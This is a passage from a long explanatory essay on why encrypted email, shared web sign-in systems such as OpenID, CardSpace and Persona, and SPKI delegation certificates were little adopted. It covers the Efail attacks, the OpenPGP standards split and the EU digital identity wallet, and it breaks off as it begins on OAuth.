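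Clark and colleagues don't discuss advertising, which is another reason for providers to keep mail readable. Google scanned the text of personal Gmail accounts to choose advertisements until 2017. It then stopped but didn't add end-to-end encryption to those accounts, so advertising can't be the whole explanation. Filtering, search and account recovery matter even to a provider that sells no advertisements.

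Providers would also have had to agree with one another. Google could encrypt mail between Gmail users by itself, but encrypting a message to an Outlook address would require Google and Microsoft to use the same formats and trust each other's key directories.

### Companies, software makers and governments

Companies wanted encryption for internal mail, but many cared more about scanning messages for malware and leaked trade secrets, which requires readable text.

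Companies have a cheaper option for mail to customers. Banks and insurers often send an ordinary email that says a message is waiting, with a link to a website where the customer logs in to read it. The customer needs only a browser and a password, so the scheme works even if customers know nothing about S/MIME. The company pays the whole cost and gets the whole benefit, including, presumably, some protection against fines and lawsuits. Clark and colleagues point out that such websites give businesses less reason to help their customers adopt end-to-end encryption.

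Software makers faced what economists call a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. If buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, they won't pay extra for a good one, and sellers of good cars leave the market. Buyers of mail software can't judge its security either, so they choose by price and convenience. A company that spends a year making its encryption safer gets little credit for it.

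Governments have both discouraged and encouraged encryption. The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for breaking export controls, because anybody abroad could download PGP. He published the source code as a book in 1995, and the government dropped the case the following year. American officials have argued since the 1990s that police with a warrant should be able to read encrypted messages. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives companies a reason to encrypt stored mail, since they may be liable if it leaks.

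Clark and colleagues describe the result as a standstill. People who insist that police must have access will never agree with supporters of end-to-end encryption, and software makers and their customers avoid choosing wrongly by staying with plain text. Privacy groups sponsored software and taught people to use it, but did not control the big providers. Users did have a choice, but most saw little need to encrypt.

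### Two standards for one job

Anyone who wanted to encrypt email had to choose between two incompatible standards, PGP and S/MIME. Companies mostly chose S/MIME, and privacy advocates mostly chose PGP. Clark and colleagues suspect that this division, and the indecision it caused among buyers, held back secure email in general.

In the threshold model, a split between incompatible systems can discourage adoption. Suppose 60% of Alice's recipients have adopted encryption, more than the 50% she needs. If half of them use PGP and half use S/MIME, each system reaches only 30% of her recipients, so neither is worth adopting on its own. She could use both, but if that doubled her cost to 100 dollars, she would break even only when everybody had adopted encryption.

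The split between the two systems probably mattered little at the university that Stransky and colleagues studied, because so few people there used either one that combining the two groups would hardly have changed anyone's decision.

### Efail and the other end of the conversation

Encryption also creates a shared maintenance problem, because a message is only as safe as the least secure program that can open it. In May 2018 a team of German and Belgian researchers published attacks that exploited this. The attacker first gets a copy of an encrypted email, perhaps taken from a hacked server years earlier, and then tricks the mail program of somebody who can decrypt it into doing so.

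The simpler attack works because emails can contain web-page code. The attacker sends Bob a message in three parts. The first part begins an instruction to load an image from the attacker's website but leaves the image's address unfinished. The second part is the old encrypted email, and the third closes the address. A vulnerable email program decrypts the middle part, joins all three into one page, and requests the image from the attacker's server, using an address that now contains the decrypted text. Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues found in *Efail* that Thunderbird had contained this flaw since its first version in 2003.

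The other attack exploits the encryption formats themselves. S/MIME used a method called cipher block chaining, which cuts the message into blocks. To recover block $i$ of the text, $P_i$, Bob's program decrypts the scrambled block $C_i$ and combines the result with the previous scrambled block:

$$P_i = D(C_i) \oplus C_{i-1}.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for a bit-by-bit comparison that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match, so combining anything with itself gives only zeros. An attacker who knows $P_i$ can change it to another text $P'$ by replacing $C_{i-1}$ with $C_{i-1} \oplus P_i \oplus P'$. When Bob's program decrypts the block, the known parts cancel and leave $P'$. The attacker doesn't need the key, and he often knows one block because S/MIME emails usually start with the same standard words. By repeating this, he can insert the code for an image request into the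 encrypted message. Each change also turns a neighbouring block into random characters, which he arranges for the program to ignore.

Poddebniak and colleagues broke up to 500 S/MIME messages with a single email. PGP was harder to attack, since it compresses text before encrypting it and has a check that detects changes. Their attacks on PGP succeeded about one time in three, because some programs displayed the altered message even when the check failed. The draft of their paper counts 23 of the 35 S/MIME programs they tested as vulnerable, while their website, EFAIL, lists 25. Among OpenPGP programs, 10 of 28 were vulnerable. These results fit the market for lemons well, since buyers could not have told beforehand which of the 35 S/MIME programs would leak.

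Alice couldn't protect herself by updating only her own software. Her program encrypted each message to her and every recipient, so an attacker could target whoever had the weakest program. If 90% of people had updated, the chance that all five people in a conversation had done so would be $0.9^5$, or about 59%.

Changing the formats was even harder. A program has to accept the old format to open years of stored mail, but then it may also accept an old message that an attacker has altered and resent. Senders also can't use the new format until their recipients' programs can read it. In *Interoperability with OpenPGP crypto-refresh* (2023), GnuPG's Werner Koch described the usual solution, in which developers first release software that can read the new format and only later release software that writes it. This works, but slowly, because both senders and recipients have to install the update.

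As a stopgap, EFAIL advised people to remove their private keys from their mail programs and copy each encrypted message into a separate program. This added a chore to a system people already found tedious, and may well have persuaded some to give up. But encrypted email had already been rare for a quarter of a century, so EFAIL can't have caused its low use.

### OpenPGP becomes two formats

OpenPGP's developers were already revising their standard, whose last major version dated from 2007. The first drafts appeared between 2016 and 2020, and GnuPG began to use some of the new formats. From 2021 the IETF's working group changed the draft heavily. Koch complained that two major implementations, including GnuPG, had tested and deployed the earlier draft years before. On 6 September 2022 GnuPG announced that it would follow the earlier draft, according to *GnuPG and OpenPGP*. Koch named his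 specification LibrePGP, and the IETF published its own as RFC 9580 in 2024.

In *Last Call*, a critique he sent to the IETF in October 2023, Koch argued that every added algorithm makes a program harder to check, and that developers have to maintain each one forever so that old files stay readable. He also defended companies that inspect their mail. The new signatures include 32 random bytes, which an employee could replace with secret data to smuggle it past a filter. The draft also discouraged a feature that lets a company revoke its employees' keys.

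Among Koch's opponents, Schäfer (2025) pointed out in *The case for OpenPGP as a collaborative effort* that many people had worked on RFC 9580 for years in public, while Koch seemed to have written LibrePGP alone. He suspected that GnuPG's old and barely tested code made its developers afraid of larger changes. PGPKeys.EU's *A Critique on "A Critique on the OpenPGP Updates"* accepted that some of Koch's points had merit but called most of them misleading. On GnuPG's side, aheinecke (2025), in *Sequoias need for churn*, considered the standard mature and "basically done" apart from small updates.

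Existing PGP users can mostly ignore the dispute. Software on both sides reads the older keys and messages, and a sender's program can detect which formats the recipient's program accepts. Problems arise with new keys because GnuPG produces its own formats by default, often without its users realising. Most Linux distributions patch it to stop this. Breitmoser (2025), in *Question on Integrity of Sequoia-PGP Developers*, knew of no other major implementation that produced RFC 9580's new format by default, although most could read it.

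The division now affects protection against quantum computers, which could one day break the RSA and elliptic-curve keys that PGP uses. In June 2026 the IETF published a standard for quantum-resistant OpenPGP. GnuPG has its own version, built from almost the same algorithms. Ivezic (2026) writes in *Post-Quantum OpenPGP Arrives* that the two versions may mix different fixed labels into the calculation of each message's key. If so, programs using different versions would compute different keys and couldn't read each other's messages. He hadn't yet tested this.

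The working group made one concession to people with older software by allowing one of the new encryption methods to work with the older type of key, so those users don't have to replace their keys completely. But an organisation may use both formats without having chosen either, because its mail program contains one OpenPGP library and its file-transfer system another. Sources also disagree about which format some programs support. Ivezic lists RNP, the library inside Thunderbird, as supporting LibrePGP, while Schäfer lists it as supporting RFC 9580.

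This dispute came three decades after PGP's release, so it can't explain why so few people adopted PGP, but it does make PGP less attractive to anyone starting now. Koch's *PGP and GnuPG specifications* (May 2026) still describes LibrePGP as a separate variant of the protocol.

### Why did people not sign their mail either?

The threshold model fits signatures badly, because Bob can read a signed message even if his program ignores the signature. If the main obstacle were recipients who hadn't adopted encryption, signing should have spread much further than encryption. It did spread further, but signed mail was still rare in Stransky and colleagues' study.

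Part of the problem is that Alice does the work of signing an email and Bob gets most of the benefit. Ozment and Schechter explain why even Bob gains little. A signature helps him recognise a genuine message, but he needs to recognise forged ones, and forgers leave the signature out. If Bob receives an unsigned email from Alice's address, he can reject it only if he knows that she always signs. Otherwise it could be a forgery, or she could have written it on a phone that doesn't have her key.

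Suppose that 5 of Bob's 500 correspondents sign their mail. If he rejects unsigned mail, he loses touch with the other 495. If he accepts everything, the signatures give him almost no protection. Rejecting unsigned mail becomes practical only once most people sign, so the recipient also faces a tipping point.

Alice could avoid the problem by telling people in a trustworthy way that she signs everything. She could phone Bob, but she can't phone everyone who might receive a forged message in her name. Ozment and Schechter suggested that domains could announce this in DNS, protected by DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS records. Domains can now announce a similar policy for DKIM signatures, but Alice has no equivalent for her own signatures.

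Signing can also have a drawback that encryption doesn't, because anybody can check a signature. If Alice writes something unwise, Bob can prove to a third party that her key signed it. Clark and colleagues mention signatures that would convince only the recipient, but hardly any mail programs have adopted them.

Signing could have led to encryption, because a signed S/MIME message carries the sender's certificate. *Understand the importance of a key in crypto design* recalls that Microsoft's Outlook Express, then one of the most widely used mail programs, had one checkbox to sign all outgoing mail and another to encrypt mail to everyone whose key the program had already collected. Two people who ticked both boxes would have encrypted their mail to each other after their first exchange. But each first needed a certificate, which was free from one authority, Thawte, but cumbersome to obtain.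 The program also treated the private key as something that needed careful protection, which didn't suit people who only wanted to sign everyday mail.

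## Why did the web not adopt OpenID, CardSpace or Persona as its common sign-in?

Few people ever sign an email, but nearly everyone who uses the web has to prove who they are to websites, usually with a password. Each site keeps its own accounts, so Alice needs a password for every one and, like many people, probably reuses a few. From 1999 onwards, several groups tried to replace these separate accounts with a common sign-in, in which Alice would choose one identity and any site would accept it. None of their systems caught on, but a button that logs people in with their Google or Facebook account did.

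### Three parties to a login

A password login involves only the user and the site. A common sign-in adds an identity provider, a service that confirms the user's identity to other sites. The site becomes a relying party because it accepts the provider's statement instead of checking a password itself. A bar does much the same when it accepts a driving licence as proof of age.

A provider can sign its statements, so a site can easily check that they are genuine. The site has more trouble deciding whether to believe the provider, and whether it wants another company involved every time a customer logs in.

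### Microsoft in the middle

Microsoft launched Passport in 1999, with itself as the only identity provider. Anyone with a Passport account could log in to every participating site and store credit card details for shopping. eBay joined in 2001, and the job site Monster was another early partner.

Passport succeeded on Microsoft's own sites. Microsoft (2005) counted over 250 million active accounts and more than a billion logins a day. But few other sites offered it, and few people used it on those that did.

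In August 2002 Microsoft settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission over the privacy and security of the personal information that Passport collected. The FTC (2002) knew of no break-in, but its chairman said it would not wait for one before acting. Monster stopped using Passport in October 2004. At the end of December eBay announced that it was leaving too, and Microsoft said it would stop trying to recruit other sites, according to HeraldNet's *Microsoft bails on Passport* (2004). The article attributed the failure to organised opposition from rival companies and a lack of interest from consumers.

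Kim Cameron, who designed identity systems at Microsoft, gave a similar explanation in *The Laws of Identity* (2005). He wrote that most outside sites saw no reason for Microsoft to take part in their relationships with their own customers, and that users weren't asking for one Microsoft service that knew about everything they did online. He generalised this into a "law" that an identity system should disclose information only to parties with a necessary and justifiable place in the relationship. Microsoft also charged sites to use Passport, which gave them another reason to stay away.

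### A web address as a username

OpenID let anyone be an identity provider. The blogging site LiveJournal designed it to let people comment on other blogs under their own identity (Kobielus, 2007). A user's identity was a web address, such as her blog's.

Suppose Alice owns the address alice.example and wants to comment on Bob's blog.

1. She types alice.example into the blog's login box.
2. The blog's software fetches that page and finds hidden lines that name her identity provider and her account there.
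3. The blog and the provider agree on a secret key $k$, unless they still have one from an earlier login.
4. The blog sends Alice's browser to the provider's site, with the address to return to.
5. The provider asks for her password, unless she has already logged in there, and asks whether she wants to confirm her identity to Bob's blog.
6. The provider sends her browser back with a message $m$, which contains her web address, the blog's address and a number that the provider uses only once. With it comes a short code $t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(m)$, a kind of hash that depends on both the message and the key.
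7. The blog computes the code again with its own copy of $k$. If the two codes match, and the message is for this blog and hasn't arrived before, Alice is logged in.

Bob's blog never receives Alice's password. She can also move to another provider by editing the hidden lines on her page, and she will still be alice.example on every site. But the provider learns which sites she logs in to and when, and if she forgets to renew her domain, whoever buys it next can log in as her.

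### Many providers, few sites

Big companies willingly became OpenID providers. In *A billion keys, but few locks*, Sun, Boshmaf and colleagues (2010) counted more than a billion accounts that could work as OpenIDs, but only a few sites that accepted them. They attributed this to a business model that gave sites too little reason to join, and found that neither users nor providers were putting enough pressure on sites to overcome that.

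Companies understandably preferred to be identity providers, since a provider's users keep coming back to it and it learns where else they go. A company that accepts another company's logins gives up some of this.

OpenID's openness also created work for the sites that accepted it. A successful login proved only that a visitor controlled some web address, and a spammer could create thousands of those. Sites also depended on providers they hadn't chosen. 37signals, which made web-based business software, dropped OpenID in May 2011 after three years. InfoQ (2011) reported that only 1% of 37signals users had adopted it, and that most of them had done so because it was once the only way to use a single login for all of the company's products. When a provider broke down, customers couldn't get into their accounts, and 37signals had to deal with the complaints.

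Users had their own doubts. In *What Makes Users Refuse Web Single Sign-On* (2011), Sun's group studied how people coped with OpenID logins.

| What participants did or thought | Share |
|---|---|
| Believed, wrongly, that the site received their OpenID password | 71% |
| Couldn't tell a fake Google login form from a real one, even when prompted | half |
| Hesitated to let the provider release their profile information | 40% |
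| Worried about using it on sites that held valuable information or that they didn't trust | 36% |
| Worried about relying on a single account for everything | 26% |

So most participants didn't know OpenID's main security benefit, that sites never received the password. The fake login form exposed a real weakness, because at step 4 the site chooses where to send the browser. A dishonest site can send Alice to a copy of her provider's login page and collect the password that opens all her accounts. Participants also had their own ways of managing passwords, which made a common login seem less useful.

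More than 60% of the study's participants said they would use such a login on sites they trusted if it had a clearer design and better privacy controls. People often say they would use something and then don't. Still, the study suggests that better software would have won over more users, though not that more sites would have accepted OpenID.

### Cards on the user's own computer

In May 2005 Microsoft announced a successor to Passport, later named CardSpace, that removed most of what sites had disliked about Passport. Any organisation could be an identity provider, Microsoft stored no personal information, and nobody had to pay to take part.

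CardSpace was a program on the user's computer that displayed identities as cards. A bank, employer or government could issue a card, and users could make their own for sites that needed no outside proof. When Alice logged in, the site requested information, such as an email address or proof that she was over 21, and CardSpace showed her which cards could supply it. She picked one, and the program obtained a signed statement from the card's issuer and passed it to the site. CardSpace could also give each site a different identifier for her, so that two sites couldn't combine their records by comparing account numbers.

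This kept a fake login form from capturing Alice's password, because she never typed one into a web page. The statement could also reveal less about her than a copy of her driving licence would, by confirming that she was over 21 without giving her date of birth.

Microsoft released CardSpace with Windows Vista and cancelled version 2.0 in February 2011. Microsoft's *Beyond Windows CardSpace* says the company released the user's half of the system before developers had the tools to build sites that accepted cards. It adds that CardSpace dated from before people commonly used one online identity across several services. Website owners often liked the idea but had more urgent problems, so they never assigned anyone to work on it. Many users got stuck the first time they saw the card window. Even those who liked it could use it only on computers with the right software, much as PGP users were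 tied to the computer that held their private key.

The blog post *On the Demise of CardSpace* blames the whole industry. It says Facebook won because its rivals kept inventing incompatible systems and arguing over questions such as whether an identity should be a card or a web address, in a market worth "$0 billion". This is partly right, but agreeing on a single format would probably not have been enough, since OpenID had more than a billion accounts and still attracted few sites.

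Cameron attributed Passport's failure to Microsoft's position between users and sites. CardSpace removed Microsoft from that position, and sites still didn't adopt it.

### An email address and a short-lived certificate

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, developed Persona, which it called BrowserID until 2012. Persona used email addresses as identities, so users did not have to learn to log in with a web address.

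Alice typed her address into a site's login window. Her browser made a key pair and sent her to a page run by her email provider, where she logged in. The provider then signed a certificate that bound her address to the new public key. The browser used the private key to sign a short statement naming the site, and sent the site both the statement and the certificate. The site checked both signatures.

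A Persona certificate did the same job as an S/MIME certificate, but the browser obtained it automatically, and it expired so soon that users never had to move it to another device or keep old keys. The browser could use it on several sites without going back to the identity provider, so the provider didn't learn which sites a user visited.

Persona was also open to everyone. Sites didn't have to register before using it, as *Persona Guiding Principles* (2016) explains, or approve each identity provider. Mozilla ran a fallback service that confirmed addresses whose providers didn't support Persona. Without this service, the system could hardly have started. If one site in ten and one email provider in ten had supported Persona, only about one login in a hundred could have used it, compared with one in ten with the fallback.

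Usage of Persona stayed low. Mozilla took its full-time developers off the project in 2014, eWeek reported, and hoped that volunteers would carry on, but hardly any did. On 11 January 2016, Ryan Kelly of Mozilla announced in *Shutting down persona.org in November 2016* that Persona would close that November because of "low, declining usage".

Mozilla's review of Persona, *Identity/Persona AAR*, lists a "three-way cold-start between users, providers, and websites" among the project's problems. Large sites could build good login pages themselves and didn't care about a shared one. Persona's brand also competed with the site's own. Mozilla saw Facebook's login as its main competitor, but couldn't offer sites access to user data as Facebook did.

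Some of Persona's mistakes were technical. Dan Callahan, who worked on it, said in a 2017 talk that many people closed its pop-up window without reading it and then wondered why they couldn't log in. Logins also had to pass through a relay run by Mozilla until browsers could do the job themselves, which none ever did. *Designing for failure* (Corbet, 2017) reports Callahan's regret that the relay's address was written into every participating site, which made it hard for anyone to take over when Mozilla left. He did think that using email addresses to identify users had worked well, because sites already had the addresses and could email users a link to set a password.

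### Why Google and Facebook succeeded

Logging in with Facebook or Google looks much like an OpenID login. The site sends the user's browser to the provider, the user logs in and agrees, and the browser returns with something the site can check. Most of these logins use OAuth 2.0, which was designed to give one service limited access to a user's account on another. Sites can use it both to identify people and to obtain some of their personal information (Morkonda Gnanasekaran, 2024).

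Sites chose Facebook's login for that information. Passport had charged them, whereas Facebook charged nothing and supplied names, email addresses, pictures and sometimes much more. The analyst firm Forrester (2011) noted another attraction, which was that a site could keep fetching fresh data after the user had left. A reader of the Linux news site LWN, gerv (2016), in *The final act for Mozilla's Persona*, doubted that anyone would choose a login that could not provide such data. He considered this one of the big reasons Persona failed, and Mozilla reached the same conclusion in its own review. These are the opinions of people close to the project, not measurements, but they fit what Sun and colleagues had found about OpenID before Persona existed.

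Users already had an account with a provider and were often logged in, so they had nothing to install or learn. New customers could press one button instead of filling in a form and inventing a password, so sites could expect fewer to give up halfway. A site could cover most of its visitors by supporting two or three providers, which were reliable and had already done some work to keep out fake accounts.

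User distrust can't be the main reason the open systems failed. The participants in Sun's study disliked releasing their profiles and depending on one account, but both objections apply at least as strongly to Facebook. Cameron's law doesn't fit the evidence well either. Facebook has no more obvious place than Microsoft in the relationship between a shop and its customers, yet many shops adopted its sign-in. They seem to have accepted an intermediary once it offered them enough.

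A site needs a registered account with a platform to use its sign-in, and the platform can withdraw that account. Callahan objected that users become subject to a third party's rules, and gave Facebook's insistence on real names as an example. Someone who uses a pseudonym for good reason may lose access to other sites if Facebook closes their account.

### What OpenID Connect kept

The OpenID name is still used in OpenID Connect, a 2014 standard that adds a proper login to OAuth 2.0. The provider gives the site an "ID token", a signed statement containing the provider's web address, the user's account number there, the site it is meant for and an expiry time. The site checks the signature with a public key that the provider publishes on the web. "Sign in with Google" works this way.

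OpenID Connect has optional parts that let a site find any user's provider and register with it automatically, so in principle Alice could still run her own provider at alice.example. But consumer sites show only a few sign-in buttons, and she can't add one. When Mozilla closed Persona, it suggested Google, Facebook and GitHub as replacements in its *Identity/Persona Shutdown Guidelines for Reliers*, and conceded that none protected privacy as well as Persona had.

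The standard works better inside organisations, as S/MIME does. An employer runs or rents one identity provider, and the services it buys for its staff accept that provider because the employer insists. The staff don't have to choose a provider themselves.

The free choice of provider survives in password resets by email. Almost any site will let Alice reset her password through a link sent to her email address, and it will accept an address at any domain, including her own. The site needs no agreement with her email provider, and the provider needs no new software. This is close to what Persona offered, with more clicks and weaker protection. Because of these resets, anyone who can read her email can usually get into her other accounts. Passkeys, a newer replacement for passwords, avoid dependence on the email provider during login by using a separate key pair for each site, with no identity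 provider.

### Credentials that the user carries

The latest designs return to CardSpace's idea of a wallet, now on a phone. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, has published two that are often used together. Verifiable credentials, first standardised in 2019, are signed statements about a person that the person keeps and shows to others. Decentralised identifiers, standardised in 2022, are names that anyone can create without going through a central registry. Each identifier leads to a document containing its owner's public keys.

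Suppose a university issues Alice a digital degree certificate. Her phone makes a key pair, and the university signs a credential that contains the public key and the facts about her degree. When an employer asks for proof, the employer's site sends a random number, and her phone signs it and returns it with the credential. The site checks the university's signature on the credential and Alice's signature on the number. The second check shows that she hasn't copied somebody else's credential. The university plays no part in this exchange and doesn't learn about it.

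Alice may want to show only part of a credential. In one common method, the issuer chooses a random number $r_i$ for each fact, computes the hash

$$h_i = H(r_i, \text{name}_i, \text{value}_i),$$

and signs the list of hashes instead of the facts. To prove that she is over 18, Alice sends the signed list together with $r_i$ and the value for that one fact. The site recomputes the hash and finds it in the list. The random numbers stop it from guessing the rest. Without them, it could hash every birth date in the past century, about 36,500 of them, and see which one matched.

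A decentralised identifier shows that somebody controls a key but, like a PGP key that nobody has signed, still doesn't show who that person is. The employer needs another way to know that the identifier on the degree belongs to the university. Issuers also need a way to revoke credentials, and if a site has to check each one with the issuer, the issuer learns where Alice uses it. Two sites can recognise her by comparing the signatures on a credential she has shown to both, unless her phone holds many copies and uses a different one each time.

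Adoption also needs issuers, wallets and sites that accept them, which is Mozilla's three-way cold start again.

### The EU Digital Identity Wallet

The European Union is trying to overcome this by law. A regulation that took effect in May 2024 requires every member state to offer residents and businesses a digital identity wallet, a phone app for documents such as identity cards, driving licences and diplomas. Public services that require electronic identification must accept it. By late 2027, medium-sized and large companies in fields such as banking, telecoms and health must also accept it where law or contract already requires them to use strong customer authentication. The largest online platforms must accept it from any user who asks to log in with it. The wallet uses selective disclosure much like the method above, but it identifies issuers mainly through certificates and official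 lists rather than decentralised identifiers.

No one had to accept earlier common sign-ins such as OpenID, CardSpace or Persona. Banks must accept the EU's digital identity wallet whether or not they see any benefit, much as Visa and Mastercard require online merchants to encrypt their connections. People can choose whether to use the wallet.

EU countries have until 24 December 2026 to launch their digital identity wallets, and most will miss the deadline. Romania launched its app at the beginning of September (Liang, 2026, *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout*). Two weeks later, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) counted only three of the 27 countries as having delivered. At the start of December, Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, said that practically no country would be on time and that he expected a launch in the first half of 2027 (Daily Baltic, 2026,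 *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027*). The European Commission was still working on the rules for certifying wallets, which may be why he counted fewer finished wallets than Euronews did.

In 2005, Cameron thought it made sense for people to use government identities for government business, but that whether they also accepted them for a family website or a hobby would depend on the culture. The regulation partly addresses this by letting people use pseudonyms wherever the law doesn't require identification. Private companies have until late 2027 to accept the wallet, so it will be at least a year before anyone can see how many people prefer it to Google's sign-in button.

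## What became of certificates that delegate authority?

When Alice signs in to a supplier's website to order office furniture, the supplier learns who she is. It must also find out whether she may spend her employer's money and whether she may authorize her colleague Bob to do so. In the 1990s a group of engineers and cryptographers designed certificates that would prove both permissions without establishing anyone's name. Industry hardly used them. Websites instead adopted OAuth, in which the service's own server decides who may do what and issues an access token.

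### Why a name rarely settles the matter

Carl Ellison, the engineer who had wanted encryption at Stratus but found nobody there to run a certificate authority, helped design a system called SPKI, for Simple Public Key Infrastructure. His co-authors included Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, and Butler Lampson of Microsoft. Ellison, Frantz and colleagues (1999) argued in *SPKI Certificate Theory* that a program that receives a certificate almost never needs the key owner's name, but it does need to check whether the owner is allowed to do what is being requested.

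Loren Kohnfelder invented certificates in his 1978 bachelor's thesis at MIT. They bound keys to names because he was trying to replace a central directory of keys. At the time, people usually met before they did business, so a name reminded them of what they already knew about someone. Ellison (2004), in *SPKI/SDSI Certificates*, called this the "Walton's Mountain" assumption, after a television series about a small rural community. The assumption fails online, where a supplier may deal for years with a customer it has never met, and a certificate that proves her name doesn't connect her to anyone the supplier already knew.

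Somebody could build a worldwide database of facts about everyone, indexed by name, but Ellison and colleagues considered that a massive violation of privacy. People also make mistakes with names. A clerk choosing the right Alice Martin from a list of long official names will probably look at the familiar part and ignore the rest.

When access depends on names, one record links the permission to a name, and a certificate links the name to a key. If the two come from different issuers, an attacker can get in by subverting either issuer. A certificate that links the permission directly to the key leaves only one issuer to subvert. The supplier can still keep a separate record of who owns each key for lawyers or investigators to consult if something goes wrong, and an error in that record doesn't let anyone in.

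The argument is weaker for email because the name matters. To encrypt a message to bob@example.com, Alice needs to know whether the key belongs to whoever uses that address.

### Names that only Alice needs to understand

People use names all the time, but mostly ones that make sense to themselves, such as the entries in an address book. Rivest and Lampson's *SDSI* (1996) proposed a system of linked local names, which the SPKI group adopted. Alice signs a certificate that defines "Bob" as a particular public key. Somebody else's "Bob" can be a different key. If Bob has defined "Dave", Alice can refer to "Bob's Dave" without knowing Dave, and her program follows the two certificates to Dave's key.

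To use such a name outside Alice's own address book, a program puts her public key, or a hash of it, in front, giving Alice's key, then "Bob", then "Dave". Since no two people should ever generate the same key, the full name is unique worldwide without any authority having to assign part of it. The X.500 names in PEM's certificates, by contrast, needed one global naming scheme and organisations willing to publish lists of their staff. To show why organisations might refuse, Ellison and colleagues used the example of the CIA contributing its list of agents.

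Several keys can share a local name, so a firm can define a group called "purchasing" by signing one certificate for each member. Names also make keys easier to replace. Bob can keep a long-lived key offline and use it only to sign a certificate that identifies the key on his current laptop. People who gave permissions to the name don't have to do anything when he buys a new laptop. In PGP's web of trust, by contrast, an owner who replaces a key has to collect other people's signatures again.

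### Joining two permissions

An SPKI permission has five parts:

- the issuer, which is the key that grants the permission
- the subject, which is the key (or local name) that receives it
- a yes or no on whether the subject may delegate it further
- the authority, meaning what the subject may do
- the validity, meaning the dates between which the permission counts

If the first subject is also the second issuer, and the first permission allows delegation, a program can join the two into one. Writing each permission as its five parts in order, the rule is

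$$(I_1, S_1, D_1, A_1, V_1) + (I_2, S_2, D_2, A_2, V_2) \rightarrow (I_1, S_2, D_2, A_1 \cap A_2, V_1 \cap V_2),$$

provided that $S_1 = I_2$ and $D_1$ is "yes". The symbol $\cap$ stands for whatever both permissions allow. For dates, that means the later start and the earlier end. If the two have nothing in common, they don't join and the request fails.

Suppose a firm lets Alice spend up to 500 dollars until 31 March and delegate that authority to others. Alice then lets Bob spend 200 dollars until 10 April, but doesn't let him delegate it further.

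| | Firm's certificate | Alice's certificate | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | firm's key | Alice's key | firm's key |
| Subject | Alice's key | Bob's key | Bob's key |
| May delegate | yes | no | no |
| Authority | up to 500 dollars | up to 200 dollars | up to 200 dollars |
| Validity | until 31 March | until 10 April | until 31 March |

Bob signs his order with his private key and sends both certificates with it. The supplier needs only one entry in its records, an entry that allows the firm's key to order goods and delegate that power. It joins this entry to the two certificates and accepts the order. It doesn't have to contact the firm or know who Bob is. A thief who copied the certificates couldn't use them without Bob's private key.

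Alice can't delegate more authority than she has. If she had written 900 dollars on Bob's certificate, his limit would still be 500 dollars. But the rule only compares limits and doesn't track total spending. Alice could sign 200-dollar certificates for Bob and nine other colleagues, and together they could spend 2,000 dollars. To hold their combined spending to 500 dollars, the supplier would have to keep a running total.

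The group disagreed about how to control the delegation of permissions. Some members wanted no control at all, because a person forbidden to delegate might lend out the private key instead, which is worse. Others wanted to limit the number of further steps, for example to three. The group settled on a yes-or-no choice because nobody could predict the right number. A user might need an extra step just to delegate to a temporary key on a laptop. A number also wouldn't have limited how many people each person could delegate to.

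Ellison and colleagues illustrated the benefit with a firewall that controls access to a network of American military computers. If the firewall kept a list of everyone allowed in, the list would be enormous and would need its own rules about who could change it, because the Army shouldn't decide which sailors get access. With SPKI, the firewall needs one entry, for the Secretary of Defense's key. The Secretary delegates to subordinates, they delegate to theirs, and eventually someone receives permission to use one protocol, without the right to pass that permission on. A sealed handheld device could check that permission.

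### Withdrawing a permission

SPKI could handle revocation more predictably than PGP, in which Alice's program can't tell from the absence of a revocation whether a key is still good. An SPKI certificate could require an online check and name the key that would sign the answer. If the check was a revocation list, each list had to carry dates, and a new one couldn't take effect until the last had expired. A program without a current list had to refuse the request, so an attacker couldn't keep a revoked certificate in use by blocking updates.

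The issuer still had to choose how long each revocation list would stay valid, and therefore how long others could act on a statement it knew to be false. An issuer that couldn't accept any delay could require a new validity check for every request. Otherwise, it could skip the checks and issue certificates that expired quickly.

If the firm withdraws Alice's permission, Bob's fails too, because the supplier can no longer join the two certificates. The firm doesn't need to know that Bob has a certificate.

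### Why SPKI stayed experimental

The SPKI working group was supposed to write internet standards. It planned to submit its specifications by May 1997 and hoped that they would serve encrypted email, web documents and payments, according to the charter on the IETF's *Concluded WG Simple Public Key Infrastructure (spki)* page. It published only two documents, the theory and Ellison (1999), *SPKI Requirements*, both in September 1999 and both classed as "Experimental" rather than as standards. The IETF's steering group, the IESG, approved the requirements in August 1999, but its notice, *Document Action* (1999), doesn't explain the classification. The working group disbanded around 2001, according to *SPKI*, a page from OASIS, another standards organisation.

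The best evidence about why the work stopped is a mailing-list post by Ellison (2003), *SDSI/SPKI background*. He wrote that the document defining the exact format of the certificates had never got past the draft stage. People were already using the draft, and other work kept getting in his way. He called this his own fault, but added that the group consisted of developers and researchers and that "standards writing is fundamentally boring".

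Ellison also described SPKI as a tool to build into other products, almost always within closed systems. His web page listed Hewlett-Packard's eSpeak, which used SPKI certificates to control access, and an open-source security toolkit from Intel. Later that day, in a message headed *closed systems*, Ellison (2003) doubted that a standard was very useful, since each system usually had one vendor. Most of the versions he had seen couldn't have worked with one another, because vendors had followed the theory but changed the format.

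The lecturer objected that independently developed services needed an open standard, and Ellison agreed. He wrote that a common format might have encouraged people to write shared tools, such as a program for viewing certificates.

Other explanations are more speculative. Ellison thought that companies selling certificates were hostile to SPKI because its designers considered a global system of names a waste of time. He was inferring their motive, and vendor hostility doesn't explain why he left a draft unfinished. He also observed that no industry had grown up around SPKI. That may have deprived it of sponsors, but the companies that did sell certificates mostly weren't making money from them. In 2005 Lopez and colleagues reported that industry hadn't adopted SPKI but gave no reason.

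A firm could have used SPKI internally even if no one else did, because it could issue every certificate itself. Firms using it with each other would have had to agree on what each permission meant. SPKI defined how to combine two permissions but left each application to define its own terms, so a supplier and its customers needed a shared way to write "may order furniture for up to 500 dollars". This would explain why SPKI stayed mostly in closed systems, but it is also an inference.

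### OAuth and the service's own pass

Websites soon had a simpler delegation problem. If Alice wanted an online printing service to fetch photos she kept on another site, she had to give it her password for that site. The printing service could then do anything in her account until she changed the password, which also cut off every other service she had given it to. A break-in at any of these services exposed everything in her account.

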